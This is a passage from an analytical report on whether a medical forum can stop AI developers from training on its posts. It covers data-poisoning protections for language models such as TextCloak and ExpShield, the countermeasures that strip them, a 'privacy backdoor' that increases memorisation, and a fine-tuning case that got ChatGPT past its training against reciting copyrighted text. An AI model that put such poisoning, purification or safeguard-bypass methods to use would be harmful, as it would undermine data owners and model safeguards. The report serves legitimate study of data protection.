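| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17.8 | 4.0 | 22% | 1.9 |
| Many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 12.8 | 9.2 | 72% | 1.2 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 12.7 | 5.5 | 43% | 1.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 6.2 | 7.3 | 118% | 6.2 |
| Medical examinations (MedQA) | 3.7 | 26.1 | 705% | 4.5 |

Two of the six tasks, school science and medical examinations, account for about three quarters of the points lost (80.3 of 106.3). On the other four, the average loss was 6.5 points, and TextCloak removed a little over half of the combined gain from training. Training on the protected mathematics problems would still have given a model owner 78% of the benefit.

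Fine-tuning cut the model's accuracy on school science questions by 41 percentage points, to 37.7%, a drop too large to be due to chance. The exact accuracy is uncertain, because the standard deviation over three runs was 6.9 points, and Zhao and colleagues report 42.7% for the same method in another experiment.

The programming result is much less certain. The test had only 32 problems, so three runs produced 96 answers. TextCloak's score corresponds to 70 correct answers and the random tokens' score to 71. On mathematics, RegText scored 35.3% and TextCloak 34.5%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

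Mathematics and programming matter most for the forum, because they are the only two of the six tasks with open-ended answers. The other four are multiple-choice, so the model picks one of a few options, much as a classifier does. TextCloak has so far clearly succeeded only on these multiple-choice questions, although Zhao and colleagues present it as extending protection from classification to open-ended generation. A doctor's answer is also far longer than any answer in these tests, except perhaps the program code.

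Zhao and colleagues trained the rewriter without some parts of the reward to see which parts mattered. The table gives Qwen3-8B's score after fine-tuning, so lower scores mean stronger protection.

| Rewriter | School science (%) | Mathematics (%) | Medical examinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 42.7 | 34.5 | 41.2 |
| Meaning and fluency only | 74.4 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| No training | 81.8 | 36.3 | 64.7 |

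Zhao and colleagues conclude that the simulated fine-tuning is the key to the method. The school science results support this, since the model's score rose by 32 points when they removed degradation from the reward. The medical results support it much less. A rewriter rewarded only for preserving meaning and fluency still lowered the model's score from 67.3% to 47.0%, a drop of 20 points compared with 26 for the full method. Its instructions still asked for misleading cues, which may have been enough to cause the drop. On mathematics, even the untrained rewriter caused more than half of the full method's drop.

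### Models that the rewriter was not trained against

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the protection works on models other than the surrogate by fine-tuning eight of them. They report four models for each task, 24 results in total. TextCloak lowered the score in all 24 compared with clean text, and in ten the model fell below its zero-shot score.

TextCloak lowered scores by an average of 16.4 points across the 24 cases, close to the drop on the surrogate. But adding random tokens to the end of each question lowered scores by an average of 7.3 points, nearly three times the drop it had caused on Qwen3-8B. In three cases, the random tokens lowered scores at least as much as TextCloak did.

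| Model and task | Zero-shot (%) | Clean text (%) | Random tokens (%) | TextCloak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, school science | 72.7 | 74.2 | 51.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, academic subjects | 44.5 | 55.6 | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-4, medical examinations | 17.5 | 61.7 | 52.8 | 53.0 |

Qwen3-14B scored 12.3% on academic subjects, which is close to random guessing because the questions have up to ten options. Five meaningless tokens can't have taught the model anything false about law or chemistry. The model may have come to rely on the tokens to tell where the question ends, or stopped giving answers in the required form, but Zhao and colleagues don't report what the wrong answers looked like.

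A large fall on an unfamiliar model therefore doesn't show that the rewriter found a pattern that works on all models, because some models do badly after fine-tuning on almost any text that differs from the test questions. The fairer measure of TextCloak is how much more harm it does than random tokens. The difference averaged about 9 points on the unfamiliar models and 15 on the surrogate, and TextCloak did more harm in 21 of the 24 cases. Its rewrites also read naturally, whereas random tokens are easy to spot and delete.

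Phi-4's scores after fine-tuning on clean text are also a poor baseline, because that training evidently went badly for reasons unrelated to any protection. On reading comprehension, the model scored 66.9% after that training but 83.1% after fine-tuning on text altered by Li, Liu and Gao's word search, which should have made the text harder to learn from. On academic subjects, the same alteration raised its score from 26.3% to 46.6%.

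The result also depends on how the model owner fine-tunes. TextCloak did the most damage when the model owner trained only a *soft prompt*, a short string of adjustable numbers placed before the question, and less when the model owner updated every weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model with more weights to adjust can adapt better to the protected text. The protection would then be weaker against a model owner with enough computing power for full fine-tuning.

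### Pictures with text, and a guarantee for pictures alone

MMGuard, Zhao and colleagues' method for pictures paired with questions, builds on Huang and colleagues' error-minimising approach. It adds faint noise to the picture and a few extra tokens to the question, choosing both to make the training answers easy to fit. But a pretrained model can still learn from the real content, so MMGuard also acts on *attention*, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input as it writes each word. One variant adjusts the noise and extra tokens until the surrogate model attends to them when it produces the answer. The other only requires the surrogate's attention to differ from its attention on the clean picture and question. A model that learns to rely on the noise and extra tokens can't do so on clean inputs, which don't contain them.

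When the researchers fine-tuned the same model that MMGuard's noise was optimised against, it often ended up close to its zero-shot score or below it. Five models that the noise wasn't optimised against scored only about 1 to 8 points lower than they did after clean fine-tuning. On radiology pictures, Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 58.8% after clean fine-tuning and 52.1% with one variant of MMGuard. Its zero-shot score was 0%, probably because its answers weren't in the required form, so MMGuard removed only 11% of the measured gain. On photographs of everyday scenes, where clean fine-tuning added just 6.9 points, the other variant removed 71% of the gain. Altering only the picture sometimes raised scores instead, and on the same photographs Llama scored 4.8 points higher than it did after clean fine-tuning.

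Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, wanted a protection with a mathematical guarantee. They worked with the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given kind of data:

Bayes error = average over x of [ 1 − max_c p(c | x) ]

Here x is a picture and p(c | x) is the probability that it belongs to category c. If 90% of the pictures that look a certain way are cats, the best possible guess is "cat", which is wrong 10% of the time. The program estimates these probabilities from the labels of similar pictures. It then shifts each picture's pixels slightly, in the direction that raises the estimated error, so that the categories start to overlap.

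On CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures that Huang and colleagues also used, Zhang and colleagues' method raised the estimated Bayes error from 5.7% to 24.5% and lowered a model's accuracy on clean test pictures from 95.1% to 28.1%. It also lowered accuracy when they altered only half of the training pictures. A model trained on the clean half alone scored 91.2%. Adding the other half, protected with Huang and colleagues' noise, raised this to 92.5%, while adding it with Zhang and colleagues' alterations lowered it to 69.7%.

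Despite the word "provably" in the title, Zhang and colleagues prove only that their procedure, with small enough steps, never lowers the estimated Bayes error of the altered pictures, not that a model trained on those pictures will do badly on clean ones. An error of 24.5% would still allow an accuracy of about 75% on the altered pictures, so it can't by itself explain an accuracy of 28% on clean ones. Most of the fall in accuracy probably comes from the difference between the altered training pictures and the clean test pictures.

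The method has no direct equivalent for the forum's archive because it needs a fixed set of categories and inputs that a program can change by tiny amounts, and the archive has neither. Zhang and colleagues leave protection against generative models to future work.

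## Can the owner at least stop a model from repeating the text?

The forum probably can't stop today's models from learning its doctors' medical knowledge, but it may be able to stop them from repeating its patients' posts. A model has *learned* from the ibuprofen exchange if it can warn a new patient, in different words, that the drug may raise blood pressure. It has *memorised* the exchange if it can reproduce it word for word.

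A model can learn the facts in a text without memorising its wording, and vice versa. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events that no model could already know about, and describe each one in a list of facts and in documents such as news articles and blog posts. They mixed these texts into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%, trained models on the mixture and asked multiple-choice questions about the events. The models memorised most of the fact lists but improved least on the questions after training on them. They improved more after training on the varied documents, but scores also rose on questions about events that the models had never trained on, so part of the gain came from getting used to the style.

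Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw only memorisation when the invented texts made up half or all of the mixture. A start-up that fine-tunes only on the forum's archive, for many passes, might get a similar result.

### What counts as repeating

A model can hold a text in its weights without producing it on request. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes this memorisation from *extraction*, where the memorised text appears in the output. Researchers usually count an extraction only if at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) match, because a model that never saw the forum can still produce a short phrase such as "take it with food" by chance.

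In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. Its match rate on passages it had never seen was about 24% of its rate on passages from its training data. A match is therefore good evidence of memorisation only if the model does clearly better on its training text than on similar new text.

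The threshold already matters in disputes. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned chatbots could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper objects that the paper counted matches as short as five words, pooled them over 100 attempts per excerpt, and used prompts that summarised the passages the models were supposed to recall. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

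### Why repetition matters on its own

For patients, a model that repeats the text is a greater danger than one that only learns from it. A model can learn how two drugs interact without revealing anything about anyone, but if it repeats Anna's post, it reveals her father's illness.

Repetition also matters more for copyright, which protects the doctors' wording but not their facts. In the GEMA case, the Munich court needed only ChatGPT's answers, not the training data, to conclude that the model had memorised the lyrics, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025). The same court has since ruled against Suno, a music generator, and compared its model to a compressed file such as an MP3, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). American courts have not yet decided whether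 weights can contain a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find one only where the work is easy to extract from the model, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026).

Commercial models can repeat famous books at length. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got four of them to reproduce between 4% and 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, though most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less. Models memorise repeated text most easily, so a forum post that appears on one page is less likely to be memorised during pretraining. It loses that advantage if the model owner makes many passes through the archive during fine-tuning.

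AI companies train their chatbots not to recite such text, but this training doesn't remove the text from the weights. Cooper describes an experiment in which Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, after which it produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. The forum would also have to trust a company it has never dealt with.

### Hidden text that only the scraper sees

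With ExpShield, designed by Liu and colleagues, the owner adds material to the page's code before releasing the text. Browsers do not display this material, but scrapers copy it along with the visible words. It can be ordinary text with a font size of zero or a position outside the screen, or an invisible character such as the zero-width space, which marks a point where a line may break. Liu and colleagues found that four popular scraping tools kept the added material.

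Readers see the original text because the owner doesn't delete or replace anything. The method also works on each text separately, so Anna could paste invisible characters into her own question if the forum's software doesn't remove them. Only the forum could add hidden text through the page's styling.

Invisible characters can become visible in some software, though. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), only 130 of 235 candidates left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and some of those 130 may still show up in certain browsers or editors. Thai and Khmer use zero-width characters for line breaks, so Liu and colleagues recommend hidden styling for those languages.

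ExpShield's *budget*, b, limits how much the owner adds. With b = 0.4, a question of 100 tokens can gain up to 40. The simplest variant scatters random tokens through the text. According to the first version of Liu and colleagues' paper, this disturbs memorisation in two ways. Because the loss is an average, adding 100 tokens to a text of 100 halves the weight of each original one. The model also learns to predict Anna's words after random tokens that nobody will type when questioning it later. Random positions work better than evenly spaced ones, because a model can learn to ignore a regular pattern.

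### Do hard words carry the memory?

In the sentence "he takes ramipril for his blood pressure", a model can easily predict "pressure" after "blood", but not "ramipril", because hundreds of other drugs could appear there. Training adjusts the weights most strongly for such hard-to-predict tokens, so Liu and colleagues propose that a model memorises a text mainly through them. They call these tokens *memorisation triggers*. The owner can find them with a small open model, because largely the same tokens were hard to predict for several models from different families.

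Liu and colleagues tested the idea by removing 40% of the tokens from the training text and then trying membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. They report the AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Training text | AUC, test using the loss on all tokens | AUC, test using only the hardest tokens |
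|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Without a random 40% of tokens | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Without the hardest 40% of tokens | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Removing the hardest tokens worked best, but removing random tokens produced a fall about three quarters as large on the first test and more than half as large on the second. The design of the second test also favours the hypothesis, since it measures only the hardest tokens, which the model never saw.

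When the training data was text, putting random tokens directly before hard tokens barely improved on placing them at random. For Llama2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, the AUC was 0.856 with this targeting and 0.852 without it. But on picture captions, the AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.509 with targeting.

The strongest variant puts an invisible character inside each hard word. GPT-2 normally reads "language" as one token, but a zero-width space after "lang" splits it into four. The model then learns to predict fragments that don't occur in ordinary text. AI services are supposed to filter invisible characters out of users' requests, so a normal question would not contain the fragments that could prompt the model to repeat the text.

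Most of the benefit seems to come from splitting words at all, rather than from choosing the hard ones. In one test on GPT-2, the AUC was 0.953 without protection, 0.766 with scattered random tokens, 0.648 with randomly chosen words split, and 0.587 with hard words split.

### Instance exploitation

An AUC describes a whole collection, but Anna wants to know about her own post. Liu and colleagues propose measuring a single text's *instance exploitation*, which is how much easier the text becomes to guess once a model has trained on it.

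Imagine somebody who knows that Anna's post is one of 100,000 candidates and has access to the model. The best strategy is to start with the candidate that has the lowest loss and work down the list, so the rank of Anna's post is the number of guesses needed. Liu and colleagues turn the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = ln(number of candidates) − ln(rank)

A common question such as "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" would rank high even if the model had never trained on it. To correct for this, they compare the model with a second one that had the same training except for the text x:

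instance exploitation of x = exposure with x − exposure without x = ln(rank without x / rank with x)

Suppose Anna's post ranks 1,000th for the model that never trained on it and 10th for the model that did. Its instance exploitation is ln(1,000 / 10) = ln 100, or about 4.6, and the guesser needs a hundredth as many guesses. A value of zero means training on the post didn't help the guesser, and a negative value means it made guessing harder. Liu and colleagues call a defence perfect if no text has a value above zero.

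Training a separate model for every text would take too long, so Liu and colleagues use one comparison model trained on none of the protected texts, and estimate the ranks from a curve fitted to the losses of other texts.

In a test on GPT-2 with a budget of 0.4, splitting hard words kept the instance exploitation of every protected text below 0.5. At 0.5, a post that ranked 1,000th without training would move up only to about 607th.

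### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on medical conversations from *MedDialog*, emails from the energy company Enron, news articles, and photograph captions. The medical conversations come from the two real health sites described at the start, so they closely resemble the forum's archive. The researchers let the models overfit slightly to make memorisation more likely. In two cases they also used a pretrained model with a *privacy backdoor*, which is tampering that makes a model memorise more. The table gives the highest AUC among four membership tests when invisible characters split the hard words.

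| Model | Data | No protection | Budget 0.4 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Medical conversations | 0.888 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| GPT-2 with backdoor | Medical conversations | 0.953 | 0.587 | 0.550 |
| OPT-350M | Emails | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.684 |
| OPT-125M with backdoor | News | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.621 |
| Llama2-7B | Medical conversations | 0.986 | 0.753 | 0.630 |
| BLIP-2 | Picture captions | 1.000 | 0.551 | 0.519 |

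The main result, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, needs a budget of 1, or about as many added tokens as original tokens. A budget of 0.4 is nearly as good for GPT-2 and for the captions, but much weaker in the other three cases. Even with a budget of 1, the AUC for Llama2-7B stays at 0.630 on long passages. On single conversations, which are closer to Anna's post, it fell from 0.936 to 0.545.

The AUC doesn't directly measure repetition. Liu and colleagues also estimated how likely a model was to produce protected sequences of 10 or 20 tokens in up to 100,000 attempts, and the protection made this less likely. These sequences are much shorter than the 50-token standard, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model could repeat a doctor's whole answer. It is more relevant to privacy, because a town, an occupation and the name of a drug fit into 20 tokens.

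All these tests use the original text, and a model might still continue the protected version if somebody gives it an opening that includes the hidden characters. On a screen, the result would look like Anna's question, since the hidden characters don't show. Liu and colleagues do not report testing this.

### What ExpShield leaves open

GPT-2 seems to have learned little from conversations protected with ExpShield, although the method does not aim to make a model worse in general. Fine-tuning on clean conversations lowered its perplexity on unseen ones from 65.4 to 38.3 (lower is better). When Liu and colleagues protected 80% of the training conversations with a budget of 1, perplexity fell only to 49.2. Leaving those conversations out would have given about 46.9, so including them made the model slightly worse. With every conversation protected, the model ended up worse than before fine-tuning.

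The forum shouldn't count on this with a current model. GPT-2 has only 124 million weights, and Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for Llama2-7B. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model gives good medical answers.

If ExpShield works, the forum would also find it harder to show that a start-up had trained on its posts. GEMA won because ChatGPT recited its members' lyrics, and an owner can also offer membership inference as evidence of use. With ExpShield, the model would neither recite the forum's posts nor react to them much more strongly than to unseen ones.

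The results also depend on Liu and colleagues' assumption that the model owner won't try to remove the hidden material before training. A start-up that deleted every zero-width character from the forum's archive would have the patients' original words again.

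## Do the protections survive a model owner who tries to undo them?

The start-up can delete every invisible character with one line of code. It can also read the paper that describes a protection, try ten ways of removing it, and keep the text until a better model comes along. The forum cannot change text that the start-up has already downloaded, so a stronger protection adopted later helps only new posts.

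Readable text also has a weakness that better engineering can't remove. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a paper on images, acknowledges that protected data keeps its visible features, so models will always have some way to learn from it. The point is stronger for text, because language models are built to read it. If a patient can work out what Anna is asking in the protected version, a good language model can too, and can then rewrite the question in plain words. In practice, the protection's strength depends on how much work this takes and how much of the data's value it recovers.

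### Cleaning and rewording the text

Zhang and Sun tested whether rewording defeats Disclaimer Injection, which puts a stern warning before each question. They had a language model reword every protected training example once, with instructions to keep the meaning and the target answer. The scores changed by less than 3% on every measure. But a model told to keep the meaning will probably keep the warning too, so the test mostly shows that the warning still works when reworded.

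A start-up that wanted the archive would try to delete the warning, which in the standard version means deleting whatever comes before the patient's own words. Zhang and Sun don't report trying this. The warnings would be easy to find. Their instructions to GPT-5.1 asked for 50 warnings, and if the forum used one pool of that size, each warning would open about 200 of its 10,000 questions. Counting repeated opening sentences would reveal them all. The forum could generate more warnings, or put them in the middle or at the end, which the method allows. Even then, a language model could probably pick out a sentence about legal liability in a question about ibuprofen.

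Java and colleagues tested RegText against random edits. They replaced words with synonyms, added spelling mistakes and inserted other words, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. On the Polarity tasks, RegText removed 60% of the gain from fine-tuning without these edits and 37% with them, measured against clean text with the same edits. The edits therefore undid more than a third of the protection, although they didn't target the words RegText had inserted.

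A model owner who knows about RegText can target the inserted words much more accurately by checking for words tied to one label. RegText's own formula would work for this, because an inserted word now occurs thousands of times, almost always under one label, and so scores close to the formula's maximum. The model owner could delete the top few words for each label and lose little else. Java and colleagues don't report this test.

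Adding eight clean examples to the input did not repair Llama-3.1-8B after it was fine-tuned on protected text. Before any fine-tuning, these examples raised the model's score on Polarity from 33.6% to 60.4%. The model fine-tuned on protected text scored about 24 points lower with the same examples. Fine-tuning on the whole clean dataset, with the random changes, reached only 63.1%, so eight examples gave about nine tenths of the gain without any training. A model owner could write eight examples by hand.

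Zhao and colleagues tried cleaning TextCloak's rewritten questions by converting them to lower case, removing punctuation, stripping spaces or paraphrasing, and report that the protection generally held. Removing punctuation helped the model owner least, as expected, since TextCloak's misleading cues are ordinary words. Paraphrasing is a more serious test, but a general paraphrase may keep the cue. A better-informed model owner would ask for a version that contains only what is needed to reach the answer.

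RegText, TextCloak and Disclaimer Injection all leave the answers unchanged, so the start-up could also throw away the forum's questions and have a language model write a new one for each doctor's answer. An answer that explains why ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and what to take instead, makes the question easy to guess. This wouldn't work for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single option, but the forum's answers are several paragraphs long. An ordinary model the size of TextCloak's rewriter could write 10,000 short questions in under an hour. None of the three groups reports testing this approach.

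### Changing how the model trains

A model owner can also leave the text as it is and use *adversarial training*. At each step, the program finds the small change to the input that would raise the loss most, then trains the model on the changed input. The model can't rely on faint patterns because the program keeps disturbing them. With pictures the program changes pixels, and with text it can change the vectors that represent the words.

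Adversarial training weakened TextCloak more than any other countermeasure Zhao and colleagues tried, though they report that the protection still worked. Full fine-tuning also weakened TextCloak but made little difference to Disclaimer Injection. In Zhang and Sun's tests, scores differed by at most 3.5% between LoRA, full fine-tuning and training with most of the model frozen.

Adversarial training has been much more damaging to protections for pictures. At the strength usually used, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports 79.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training on its protected pictures and 80.6% after the same training on clean ones. Zhang and colleagues, whose method raises the Bayes error, report that adversarial training lifted accuracy on their protected pictures from 28.1% to 74.5%. They call the resulting model largely unusable because ordinary training on clean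 pictures reaches 95%. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, to 80.6% in the *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* test and to 85.0% in one by Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*. Measured against those figures, the protection lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 10 points, rather than the 21 points implied by the comparison with ordinary training.

The remaining argument for such protections is that adversarial training takes far more computing. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes this as a practical victory for the data owner, and it may be one against a developer who trains on billions of items. But if the search for the worst change takes seven extra passes per training step, as in that paper's tests, ChatDoctor's three hours of fine-tuning would grow to only about a day.

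### Mixing protected text with clean text

Model owners rarely train on one source alone, so it matters whether protections still work when protected data is mixed with clean data. The published results seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier methods no longer make data unlearnable once a model owner mixes in clean data. With Huang and colleagues' noise on CIFAR-10, a model trained only on protected pictures scored 20.5%, while one trained on equal numbers of protected and clean pictures scored 92.5%. Zhao and colleagues found almost the reverse for text. They mixed protected science questions from ARC-Challenge with clean ones from a similar collection, OpenBookQA. When only 20% of the questions were protected, the score fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. A similar mixture of medical questions lowered the score from 62.7% to 32.0%.

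Much of the conflict comes from the two aims a protection can have, which are to deny the model owner any benefit and to damage the model. Zhang and colleagues treat the high score in the mixture as a failure, but Huang and colleagues' noise failed only to damage the model and mostly succeeded in denying benefit. The clean half alone gave 91.2%, and all the pictures without protection gave 95.1%. Adding the second half raised the score by 4.0 points when it was clean and by 1.4 when it was protected, so the noise removed about 66% of the gain those pictures offered.

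*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* explains why a protection can do one without the other. Let L_c be the loss on the clean part of the data, L_u the loss on the protected part and α the protected share. In one training step of size η, the clean loss changes by

−η ∇L_c · [ α∇L_u + (1 − α)∇L_c ]

The gradient ∇L_c gives the direction in the space of weights in which the clean loss rises fastest, and ∇L_u does the same for the protected loss. If the two directions are perpendicular, their product is zero and the change becomes

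−η (1 − α) ‖∇L_c‖²

This is always negative or zero, so the model keeps learning from the clean data, but more slowly. The paper's measurements on pictures support the assumption that the directions are nearly perpendicular. In its experiments, adding 45,000 protected pictures helped a model less than adding 5,000 clean ones, but did not harm it.

The gradients of the protected and clean questions can't have been perpendicular in TextCloak's result. With α = 0.2, the formula makes the clean loss rise only if ∇L_c · ∇L_u is below −4‖∇L_c‖². The protected gradient would need a component opposite the clean gradient and more than four times its size. This is at least plausible, because TextCloak favours rewrites that raise the surrogate's errors on clean questions after one training step, which in effect selects text whose gradient opposes that of clean text. Zhao and colleagues don't report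 measuring the gradients, so this is an inference.

The result is weaker evidence about the forum's real situation, because protected examples made up a large share of the 1,000 that Zhao and colleagues used, whereas the forum's archive would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining collection. The score without any protected text, 91.2%, also seems to come from training on OpenBookQA alone. Training on clean ARC-Challenge questions gave 91.9%, so a model owner who already had OpenBookQA had almost nothing to gain from ARC-Challenge, even without protection.

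A model owner who tests the fine-tuned model would also notice a score far below the 78.7% that Qwen3-8B gets with no fine-tuning. If the training data came from five websites, the owner could find which one lowered the score by fine-tuning five more times, leaving out a different site each time.

### Clean copies of the same text

Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens if some of the original text leaks, by mixing protected questions with clean ones from the same dataset. With 20% protected, the score on school science fell from 91.7% to 49.2%, and on medical examinations from 63.9% to 31.3%. At intermediate shares, clean copies restored part of the science score. With 80% protected, the model did as badly as with full protection. They conclude that a leak helps only if it covers nearly the whole dataset.

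That conclusion holds only for a model owner who can't tell the clean copies from the protected ones. An owner with 800 clean questions and 200 protected ones would do better to train on only the clean ones. Clean copies normally come from a different place, such as an old crawl, so they are easy to tell apart from protected ones.

Old copies may also help a model owner undo the protection. If the forum republishes its archive in protected form, the owner can match thousands of clean questions with their protected versions. If the protection method inserts words, comparing the two versions reveals the inserted words. With TextCloak, the owner could train a model on these pairs to turn protected questions back into clean ones.

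### Starting from a pretrained model

Researchers developed protections for pictures mostly on models that started from random weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, repeated the tests on a ResNet-18, a standard image model, pretrained on the large ImageNet collection. Fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the model scored 84.1%. With six older protections, it scored between 23.2% and 82.7%, and above 60% for four of the six. The protections were meant to bring it down to about 10%, the level of random guessing. Five of them had kept the same kind of model below 17% when it started from random weights.

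To check that pretraining was the cause, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones step by step, and the protections grew stronger. A pretrained model can already recognise wings and wheels, so it can reach the right label through the real content instead of the noise. The data owner can't fix this just by preparing the noise on a pretrained surrogate. When Li and colleagues used such a surrogate with Huang and colleagues' method, the model owner's score fell only from 61.8% to 59.8%.

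BAIT makes the noise compete with what a pretrained model has already learned. It adds the noise for "dog" to a picture of a cat and adjusts that noise until a surrogate model classifies the picture as a dog. Each published picture then carries the noise for its true category, so a model trained on these pictures learns to classify by the noise. BAIT reduced the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.4%.

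Freezing part of the model weakens protections further. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze the first two of a pretrained model's four blocks. With one older protection, AR, the model scored 79.3%, compared with 13.9% when the whole model could change. They suggest that the early blocks respond to natural features, such as the shapes of objects, and filter out noise that doesn't resemble them. Noise prepared for one set of pretrained weights also worked poorly on others, which is a problem for a data owner who doesn't know which model a stranger will use.

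CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures with captions, scored 79.2% on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning on clean pictures raised that to 90.5%. In Cai and colleagues' test, five older protections removed between 0.3% and 8% of that gain. FUSE, their new method, removed 38%.

The newest protections for text, TextCloak and Disclaimer Injection, worked against pretrained language models from the start. Freezing layers may matter less for text, since it changed little in Zhang and Sun's test. A more worrying result is that image models with richer pretraining resisted protection more. Some of the newer designs Li and colleagues tried kept over 90% accuracy on pictures protected by an older method. If language models behave the same way, a protection that works against an eight-billion-weight model from 2025 may fail against its successors.

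### What happened to protected pictures

A model owner can also try to strip out the noise before training, which researchers call purification. The crudest method is a low-pass filter, which blurs away fine detail and keeps the broad shapes. JPEG compression does something similar. D-VAE is a neural network that learns to separate the protective noise from the picture. The table shows how well Huang and colleagues' 2021 noise withstands these and other countermeasures on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the score when the model owner treats clean pictures in the same way.

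| Countermeasure | Tested by | Trained on protected pictures (%) | Trained on clean pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cai and colleagues | 16.4 | 94.7 |
| Low-pass filter | Cai and colleagues | 23.6 | 90.4 |
| Pretrained model | Li and colleagues | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| Pretrained model, first two blocks frozen | Wang and colleagues | 64.9 | 90.5 |
| Strongest JPEG compression | *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | 80.9 | 83.9 |
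| Adversarial training | Cai and colleagues | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| D-VAE | Cai and colleagues | 91.4 | 93.3 |

This noise resisted the filter better than most. With Yu and colleagues' simple codes, the model reached 13.5% before filtering and 54.2% after.

Newer methods repair some of these weaknesses. FUSE spreads its noise over both fine detail and broad shapes, and kept the model's accuracy at 10.1% after filtering, 12.2% after D-VAE and 10.8% after adversarial training. But under the strongest JPEG compression combined with a filter, the model reached 54.6%, and on CLIP the model owner kept most of the gain. BAIT also failed under the strongest compression, where the model reached 68.1%. Li and colleagues point out that compression this strong visibly spoils the pictures. But a model trained on clean pictures compressed just as heavily scored 74.0%, so a model owner could accept a loss of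 ten points and defeat most of the protection.

FUSE and BAIT don't help anyone who has already published pictures with the 2021 noise. For text, the counterpart of D-VAE is a language model that rewrites the text, and a model owner can use an existing one.

### What a guarantee covers

Some researchers have looked for protections with a mathematical guarantee. Provably Unlearnable Examples (PUE), a 2024 method for pictures, comes with a certificate that Wang and colleagues describe as an upper limit on the test accuracy a model can reach. Its inventors derive the limit by *parametric smoothing*, which studies how a model behaves when its weights change at random. The limit covers models whose weights stay close to those analysed, and it doesn't cover a model owner who starts from very different weights or alters the pictures first.

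In Cai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, a model trained on PUE's pictures scored 2.6%. After a low-pass filter was applied to the pictures, the score rose to 56.2%, compared with 63.2% for clean pictures with the same filter. The certificate may still be correct, because using the filter falls outside its conditions.

Zhang and colleagues extend their guarantee about the estimated Bayes error to the case where the data owner can alter only part of the data. However, the estimate depends on how similar the pictures are as measured by one model, a ResNet-18. A model owner who uses a different model may find the same pictures much easier to tell apart.

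RegText, TextCloak and Disclaimer Injection come with no guarantee about the trained model. A guarantee useful to the forum would have to hold for any starting model and after any rewording that keeps the question understandable. That seems unachievable for text that people can read normally, because a person could always rewrite a question in their own words.

### What a convincing test would include

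Java and colleagues, Zhang and Sun, and Zhao and colleagues each tested their own method against countermeasures they chose themselves. Who does the testing affects the results. RegText did far better in Java and colleagues' own experiments than in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Part of the gap arose because Zhao and colleagues used harder tasks that suited RegText less, but a method's inventor is also less likely to choose such tasks. TextCloak also needs to be tested by people who want to break it.

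Those testers should also use larger models. The largest model in the TextCloak experiments had about 20 billion weights, and the largest in Zhang and Sun's had 70 billion. A start-up would probably fine-tune a model of that size or smaller, so the existing tests are relevant to the forum. But the start-up could first clean the archive with one of the strongest commercial models, and tests that paraphrase with a weak model are little evidence of what a strong one could remove.

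The opponent in the test should know the method. TextCloak's code is public, so a model owner can run it on their own text, produce as many pairs of clean and protected questions as they like, and train a model to reverse the change. The testers should have a fixed budget, perhaps a week and a few graphics processors, and should try simple measures first, such as deleting added sentences, checking for words tied to one label and writing new questions from the answers. They should report how much of the gain from fine-tuning the protection still removes after their best attempt, not the average over all attempts, since a model owner would keep only the best model. For the forum, the test would also need long answers to patients' questions, and doctors to judge them.

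The testers should also record how much time and money the best attempt took. The forum still has a reason to use a breakable protection if removing it costs a start-up more than a licence for the archive.

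## Can the owner prove afterwards that the text was used?

A start-up that strips the protection keeps most of the archive's value, so the forum has to rely on the law. Copyright and data-protection claims both need some evidence that the company trained on the forum's text, but the company keeps its training files private. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma* (Morgante, 2025) raised this problem after a federal judge dismissed a group of authors' direct infringement claim in August 2025.

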